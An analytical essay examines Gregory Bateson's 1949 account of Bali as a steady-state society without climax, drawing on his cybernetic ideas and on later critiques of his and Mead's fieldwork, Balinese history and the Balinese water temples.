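Bateson described several possible controls on escalation. A self-corrective circuit may begin to act when the escalation reaches a certain intensity, as when a government steps in to limit economic competition. Another cumulative interaction may work in the opposite direction and draw people together. Friction, fatigue or a shortage of energy may have little effect at first but a greater one as the escalation intensifies.

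Bateson thought that most situations in Bali kept cumulative interaction from starting. People's ethos alone was not enough to maintain the steady state, so the village or some other body occasionally corrected infractions. He considered this intermittent correction very different from the restraints that must act constantly in a society like the Iatmul.

Bateson's contrast between competitive and uncompetitive societies is less sharp than he made it. In his own example, the government restrains competition only when it has gone far enough. The umpire in the token game intervenes in only one bet in eight, although the players never stop competing. An anthropologist who saw a village council intervene now and then therefore could not infer that the villagers were uncompetitive. To tell the two kinds of society apart, the anthropologist would have to observe what people did when nobody was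 likely to correct them. Bateson acknowledged that the corrective mechanism in Bali still needed detailed study.

### Calcium and money

Part of this argument goes back to 1942, when Bateson commented on a paper by Mead about using social science in planning. Mead wanted planners to look for the value in an action itself rather than justify it by a fixed goal. Bateson agreed, and pointed out that people, unlike hammers and other tools, learn from how they are used. Children whom a planner trains to spy on their parents will carry what they learn into all their later dealings with authority. Bateson did not yet discuss limits or optimum amounts, but the idea of valuing an action for itself matches what he later wrote about Balinese temple offerings.

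In the lecture "From Versailles to Cybernetics", Bateson returned to games. He worried that governments might use computers and game theory to find the best moves in international politics, and so bind themselves more tightly to the existing rules when they needed to change them. He had given the power to change the rules to the umpire. He ended the lecture hopefully, suggesting that cybernetics might offer "a means of changing our philosophy of control". His daughter, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, drew attention to this ending in *Mary Catherine Bateson’s note of thanks (and warning) to the ASC*, a message to the American Society for Cybernetics.

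"Conscious Purpose versus Nature" applies similar reasoning to ecology. Bateson argued that people pursuing a goal notice only the part of a circuit that leads to it, and so disturb the rest. In a balanced wood, every species could multiply exponentially, but the others keep it in check. Oddly, by the 1949 essay's distinctions, such a wood resembles the Iatmul more than the Balinese, because growth could start at any time and only constant restraint prevents it.

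The tightrope walker reappears as an acrobat in "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization". The acrobat must be free to move his arms or he will fall. While he is learning, he also needs a net so that he is free to make mistakes. The arms illustrate Ashby's point about variables that must stay free, and the net prevents ruin, as the umpire does.

Bateson (1979) stated the idea about values most generally in *Mind and Nature*, where he claimed that biology has no monotone values. Anything an organism needs, such as calcium, has a best amount, and more than that is harmful. Money is different because people suppose that more of it is always better.

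This claim goes too far if it is meant to cover everything in biology. Ashby noted that chimneys keep the smoke in a room near its optimum, "which is zero", so with smoke, less is always better. The claim is more plausible for things that an organism needs. The contrast with money also depends on how people use money. By Bateson's account, most Balinese saved only for the next ceremony, so they evidently did not treat more money as always better.

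### How much came from Bali?

Bateson credited his later essays more to the Macy conferences on cybernetics than to what he learned in Bali. In the foreword to his collected essays, he wrote that everything he had written since the Second World War showed his debt to the conferences' members, including von Neumann. A Guggenheim Fellowship supported his first attempts to combine cybernetics with anthropology. The Bali essay also acknowledges a Guggenheim Fellowship, so it was probably one of those attempts.

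Bateson also dated the turning point in his thinking to 1942, during his work on national character. He had noticed that in England the child watches while the parents show off, whereas in America the parents watch the child. Watching therefore goes with dependence in England and with authority in America. He called this "end-linkage". He wrote in his "Comment on Part II" that from then on he concentrated on the structure of the situations in which people act rather than on how intense their interactions become. The same preference appears in *Mind and Nature*, where Bateson praises an art student who saw that a crab's two claws, though unequal in size, are made of the same parts.

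Bali may have contributed to Bateson's ideas independently of cybernetics. He published his description of Balinese adults enjoying activity without a goal in 1941, a year before he heard about feedback, so cybernetics cannot have suggested it. But the general principles in the 1949 essay don't depend on that observation. The calcium example comes from physiology, and the idea that some variables must stay free comes from Ashby. Guddemi, in *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind*, describes Bateson's later work as a departure from conventional anthropology towards communication, psychiatry, animal behaviour and cybernetics, where he could find examples of self-correction without going back to his Balinese notes.

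In Bali, Bateson observed firsthand people who seemed to live by values with an upper limit. If he misunderstood them, his points about calcium and governors would still hold, but he would lose his main evidence that a whole society can work in a similar way.

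## Is Bateson's picture of Bali accurate?

Most critics of Bateson's work on Bali have focused on *Balinese Character*, his 1942 book with Mead, and only a few discuss the 1949 essay. Because the essay relies on the book's plates, criticism of the fieldwork and photographs affects both. But the essay's argument doesn't depend on the book's most notorious conclusion, that normal Balinese adjustment resembled what Western psychiatrists call schizoid, or withdrawn and emotionally cold.

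### What the fieldwork could show

Bateson may have accepted that the Balinese lacked schismogenesis before he had seen much of them. He had written a research proposal to continue his work on the subject in Bali, but Mead believed the Balinese were too loosely attached to one another for schismogenesis to occur. De Laat (2003), relying on Gerald Sullivan's study of the field notes, reports in *Multiplicity of Balinese Characters* that the couple argued about this for several days early in their stay and that Bateson gave in. The essay mentions only his inarticulate feeling that his old concepts did not suit Bali. Mead may have been right, and Bateson did later list exceptions, but if he had already agreed that schismogenesis was absent, he was less likely to look for it.

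Their main village, Bajoeng Gede, was also unusual. It had about 500 people, and the couple chose it partly for its distance from the Indian-influenced southern plains. They concentrated their photography on one extended family. *The Photogenic Cannot Be Tamed* (Rony, 2006) quotes their report that the whole village suffered from hypothyroidism and that about 15 per cent of the people had a conspicuous goitre. The couple welcomed this because it slowed people down and made them easier to film, and they thought it simplified people's actions without changing the pattern. But a shortage of thyroid hormone can make people tired and listless, so it might explain some of the calm that Bateson attributed to upbringing.

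The essay also draws on evidence from outside this village. The couple filmed trance in Pagoetan, a richer lowland village, and commissioned and collected more than 1,200 works of art from over 80 people in and around Batuan, in the south, according to SAPIENS's *The Vibrant Worlds of Batuan Paintings in Bali*. Many of the Batuan artists painted people's efforts to maintain harmony and the invisible powers that threaten to upset human life. This fits Bateson's emphasis on balance, although the artists evidently did not take balance for granted.

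Bateson and Mead made about 4,000 prints from their photographs. De Laat reports that they were short of time and money and chose the pictures for the book from the first three-quarters of the images they reviewed. They admitted that their film recorded more of the active and interesting moments. This bias should have favoured quarrels and climaxes, so it can't explain why they reported so few. Selecting pictures to illustrate a thesis is a more serious problem, because pictures chosen that way can't show how often something happened. Sullivan also found that some of Mead's notes did not match the photographs they were meant to describe.

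In the late 1980s, the historian Tessel Pollmann asked Balinese people what they had thought of Bateson and Mead. Much of Rony's account draws on Pollmann's *Margaret Mead's Balinese* (1990). I Madé Kalér, the couple's secretary, said he had never been completely frank with them because talking was too dangerous under the Dutch, and that Mead never raised politics. Kalér was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and Indonesia had since become independent, which may have affected what he emphasized. But if he was right, the essay is missing evidence it needs, because people would have been most likely to hide quarrels over taxes, forced labour or Dutch rule.

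### Calm as an effort

In *The Balinese People* (1992), the psychiatrists Gordon Jensen, an American, and Luh Ketut Suryani, a Balinese, re-examined Mead and Bateson's 1942 book. They called its basic assumptions flawed and its portrait misleading even for the Balinese of the 1930s. Steinmayer's newspaper review, *Wrong views of the Balinese corrected* (1992), describes some of their reasons. Jensen and Suryani thought Mead and Bateson had mistaken the effects of parasites and disease in children for apathy and hostility, and had treated villagers' awkwardness in front of strange white visitors as a trait of all Balinese.

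Some of Jensen and Suryani's findings also conflict with the essay. Bateson thought Balinese children learned to distrust emotional involvement, whereas Jensen and Suryani thought Balinese parents taught them trust. They interpreted the apparent lack of emotion as a technique for dealing with difficult feelings. People could also express these feelings through art and through cathartic religious ceremonies, which provide the release that Bateson thought the Balinese did without.

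Steinmayer wrote that the two psychiatrists "quite demolish" the earlier work, although he added that he could not judge them as a psychologist would. His claim that Mead and Bateson never bothered to ask the Balinese to explain themselves is overstated. De Laat notes that they showed their trance films to Balinese people and asked whether the dancers were really in trance, and the essay reports villagers' answers about the ditch and the council.

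Jensen and Suryani also partly support Bateson. They found that the Balinese prize harmony between people and have techniques for keeping it. Two men who register a quarrel and stop speaking could be using one of these techniques. The psychiatrists therefore agree with Bateson about much of the behaviour but disagree with him about what people feel at the time.

The Norwegian anthropologist Unni Wikan, who did her fieldwork in the 1980s, largely in north Bali, came to a similar view. *Beyond the Words* (Wikan 1992) lists the "lack of climax" among the ideas that had made the Balinese seem "brilliantly exotic". She took the phrase from the 1942 book, but Bateson's essay makes the same claim. The people she knew seemed ordinary by comparison. In her earlier book on Bali, she asked how the Balinese manage to show the bright, composed face that they consider crucial to self-respect. She argued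 that this took constant effort, partly because people feared that anyone they offended might attack them with black magic.

One of Wikan's stories shows how misleading a calm face can be. She persuaded a devout Muslim friend, whose family had suffered a series of misfortunes, to visit a Hindu healer. The healer blamed the misfortunes on black magic, spirits and a promise that the husband's ancestors had not kept. Wikan was distressed because she thought this would offend her friend. The friend gave no sign of what she thought, and a photograph of the consultation would have shown only her composure. But on the way home she was radiant and said that everything the healer had told her was true.

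Wikan's account suggests that the Balinese respond strongly to provocation but restrain themselves. If they hold back because they fear magical attack, the restraint is constant, and Bali is more like Iatmul society than Bateson thought.

### Did Balinese life lack climaxes?

In a footnote to *The missing subject*, the anthropologist Mark Hobart discusses the essay's terms, including "steady state", and asks by what criteria Bateson decided that the Balinese were without climax. Bateson never defined a climax precisely enough for two observers to agree on whether they had seen one. Hobart also refers readers to a dozen pages in which Jensen and Suryani criticize the idea.

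Trance is a good test of Bateson's picture because he saw signs of a plateau there. Jane Belo, an American who filmed the Pagoetan dancers alongside him, considered treating their dagger dances as a sequence "leading up to the wild outbreak in self-stabbing" (quoted by Rony). The troupe often danced for tourists, who may have influenced the order of events. But Belo also saw what sounds much more like a climax than a plateau at temple festivals, where older women would suddenly throw themselves into the middle of things at the height of the trance, after three or four hours of preliminary ritual.

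During one of the filmed performances, the dancers trampled a man called Rawa, whom other villagers despised for fawning on Europeans. He had stabbed himself and drawn blood, which they took as proof that he was faking trance. The attack fits Bateson's 1941 explanation of Balinese rage, but Mead does not explain it in her commentary on the film, and Bateson did not use it in the essay. Suryanegara explains that McPhee fitted recordings from 1928 to the pictures, so the soundtrack cannot show whether music built up to the attack.

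Balinese music only partly supports Bateson's picture. By the 1930s a style called kebyar, which had appeared in north Bali in the 1910s, was popular over much of the island. Its pieces often open with a sudden loud burst from the whole orchestra and then change speed and volume abruptly, so they do not sustain a level of intensity as Bateson's claim about plateaus would require. Kebyar fits his claim about climax better, because a piece that begins with its most violent moment does not build up to it.

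In another essay, *As they like it*, Hobart describes asking dancers what a difficult side-to-side head movement meant. They laughed and told him it meant nothing. People admired it because it was hard to do well. This supports Bateson's view that the Balinese value an activity for itself. But Hobart also reports that a dancer with full control of the body makes the audience feel tickled and aroused, so people can value an activity for itself without keeping their feelings level.

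Hobart calls it "overinterpreting" to insist on one interpretation when others are equally plausible. His main targets are the anthropologists Clifford Geertz and James Boon, but Bateson's account of storytelling is a fair example. Hobart confirms that listeners often interrupt Balinese storytellers. Bateson thought the interruptions broke the tension, whereas Hobart treats them as dialogue through which the audience helps shape the story. Neither man offers a test that would decide between the two interpretations.

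Later writers who repeat the claim about climax do not necessarily confirm it. Geertz included an "absence of climax" in his 1966 account of Balinese social life, but Hobart says Geertz took the idea chiefly from Bateson's 1949 essay.

### Rank and rivalry

Geertz's own fieldwork in 1958 gives better evidence about competition. In "Deep Play" (1972), he described cockfights in a village where four large kin groups constantly competed. A man was expected to bet on a bird from his own group when it fought an outsider's. The most exciting matches were between birds whose owners were close in status, and each owner and his backers bet large sums at even odds. Yet Geertz concluded that nobody's rank really changed as a result.

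This undermines Bateson's claim that rivalry did not motivate the Balinese, but supports his claim about the steady state. The men competed with their equals, became very excited and ended up roughly where they had started. Geertz did not work in the mountains, where Bateson had reported no factions, so the two accounts of village politics could both be right.

Other Balinese did try to change their rank. In the 1920s, educated commoners and defenders of caste privilege attacked each other in rival periodicals. The Dutch generally exempted people with high-caste titles from forced labour on roads and other public works, so families had a practical reason to claim such titles. Bateson could reply that colonial rule created this incentive, but their efforts still show that Balinese people would compete for rank when they had something to gain, and that the hierarchy was less fixed than he thought.

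Rivalry over status also had older roots. Hobart describes lords of the period after 1651 who modelled themselves on Panji, a hero of romance who must prove his superiority in war and in bed before others recognize him. Rival noble families kept chronicles that disagreed about the past. One Balinese nobleman complained to Hobart that a book by Clifford and Hildred Geertz presented one family's side of such a dispute as fact.

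In "Morale and National Character", Bateson wrote that Bali "completely lacks the ostentatious gift-giving" found among many other peoples. That may have been true of gifts, but the courts did compete in display. Hobart mentions great ritual contests, which are prominent in rulers' descriptions of themselves during and after colonial rule but missing from earlier accounts. At Klungkung, one of the main courts, royal ceremonies seem to have become especially spectacular only once the rulers had to deal with the approaching Dutch, so some of the splendour may have come from political pressure rather than long-standing custom.

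### Plenty and poverty

Bateson ruled out need as a motive, but Rony describes Bajoeng Gede as extremely poor and lists poverty, disease, child labour and compulsory labour among the things Mead and Bateson left out. She attributes the village's goitres to poverty and malnourishment. Goitre usually comes from a lack of iodine, which is common in mountain regions even where people have enough to eat, so goitre alone is not evidence of hunger. The lowlands had troubles too, because the Depression lowered the price of Bali's exports while landholders still owed tax in cash.

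Some Balinese were working to pay taxes or because the government made them, which weakens the essay's explanation of why people were so busy. It weakens Bateson's account of ceremonies less. Poor families who spent their savings on a temple feast were clearly not trying to accumulate as much money as possible. They may have been under pressure from their neighbours, however, and Bateson's evidence does not rule this out.

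### Before and after the Dutch conquest

Bali before the Europeans came doesn't look steady in the history that Hobart summarizes, although the Balinese described it that way. In the sixteenth century the ruler of Gèlgèl claimed authority from parts of East Java to the island of Sumbawa. By 1651 the kingdom had reputedly broken up into small realms, and by the nineteenth century there were nine identifiable kingdoms. Gusti Panji Sakti of Bulèlèng raided other parts of Bali, and Balinese took part in conquests and the slave trade abroad. Foreign writers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries described the Balinese as savage and warlike.

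Karangasem, which Bateson treated as an exception, was therefore not the only one. He could answer that he claimed only to report how people in the 1930s remembered the old wars. But he also took the deserted land between kingdoms as a sign of mutual avoidance, and people may have left that land because raiders and slavers made it dangerous. In that case the land was empty because of war, and its emptiness is not evidence that the Balinese disliked war.

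Dutch troops shot down the court of Badung in 1906, and by 1908 the whole island was under Dutch rule. The colonial government then tried to preserve Bali as a "living museum", as SAPIENS and others call it. Hobart, drawing on the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt, points out that a government can't abolish rulers' power, impose peace and still leave a culture essentially unchanged. When Bateson arrived in 1936, the kingdoms had been unable to fight one another for nearly thirty years.

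The Dutch in effect acted as the umpire in Bateson's model, at least between kingdoms, but he left them out and looked for the causes of peace in childhood, rank and balance. Colonial rule can explain why there were no wars to observe, though not why a mother ignored her child's tantrum.

Bateson had some influence on how outsiders saw Bali. Witton, in *Bali's other face*, credits the historian Adrian Vickers with showing how foreign scholars constructed the myth of Bali as a harmonious, apolitical paradise. *Ethnicity and Violence in Bali* (2020) names the 1949 essay as an especially influential source of that image. It also attributes to Bateson the theory that the Balinese accepted changes only when they could keep their traditional way of life. This overstates how much he theorized about tradition, since the essay is mainly about how daily and ceremonial life kept going.

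### The killings of 1965–66

After a failed coup in Jakarta in 1965, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed Communists and people they accused of being Communists. Bali was one of the worst-affected regions. Geertz estimated that 40,000 to 80,000 people died there, out of a population of about two million, while Rony gives a figure of 100,000. These estimates amount to between about 2 and 5 per cent of the population. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Professional Blindness and Missing the Mark* notes that Bali had violent political conflict both before and after Geertz's fieldwork there in 1958.

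These killings are not evidence that villages in the 1930s were full of hidden escalation. They came more than 25 years later, after a Japanese occupation, a war of independence and bitter disputes over land, and the army played a large part in them. The party rivalry of the preceding years is a better candidate for schismogenesis than the killing of prisoners, in which the two sides do not provoke each other. Witton, reviewing Geoffrey Robinson's history of political violence in Bali, traces the deep social and economic divisions behind such conflicts to colonial times.

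But many of the adults of 1965 had been children when Bateson was in Bali. If Balinese childhood taught people to avoid escalation, a large number of them still took part in mass killing or helped those who did. At most, this upbringing prevented escalation under particular political conditions.

The aftermath also bears on Bateson's uncertainty about whether formal avoidance keeps a quarrel as it is. Inside Indonesia describes a man who put a family's inherited land in his own name while his brother was in prison as a suspected Communist sympathizer. The brother's family watched the other household live on the rent in hard times. This is only one family, but their resentment has lasted for decades without an open fight.

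### Bateson's caveats and the water temples

Bateson anticipated some of these objections. He added caveats about Karangasem and childhood learning, and he wrote at the start of the essay that social scientists' concepts were loosely defined and their hypotheses usually too vague for a decisive test. These admissions are to his credit, but they don't make his conclusions any safer, because a claim gains little support from going unrefuted if nobody can say what would count against it.

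The anthropologist Sally Ann Ness partly defends Mead and Bateson's collaboration in *Bali, the Camera, and Dance* (2008). She credits them with discovering that bodily practices can convey meaning in ways much closer to language than anyone had suspected, and considers their use of film essential to the discovery. She accepts that the Bali they lived in was largely of their own making, but thinks the island's real complexity still affected their work and helped them reach their insights. Her defence makes it easier to take Bateson's photograph of the girl balancing on a man's shoulders seriously, but it does not establish that villagers treated one another in the same way.

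Better evidence of self-regulation in Bali comes from irrigation. In *Priests and Programmers* (1991), the American anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing described how rice farmers' associations coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. Leaving neighbouring fields fallow at the same time starves the pests, but then all the farmers need water at once. Staggered planting spreads the demand for water but feeds the pests all year. In the 1970s the government urged farmers to plant as often as they could, and pest outbreaks and water shortages followed. Many farmers later went back to the temple schedules.

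Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then built a computer model of 172 associations along two rivers. Each association started with a random planting schedule and, after every simulated year, copied any neighbour that had harvested more. Groups with shared schedules soon formed, much like those the real temples coordinate, and average harvests rose.

The case fits the general principles Bateson took from Ashby. Planting as often as possible damaged the system, and harvests were steadier when farmers could adjust their timing to one another. But the farmers in the model want bigger harvests and imitate whoever is doing best. They have no distrust of climax, no fixed ranks and no special feeling for balance. So, at least in the rice fields, a steady system does not require people with the character Bateson described.
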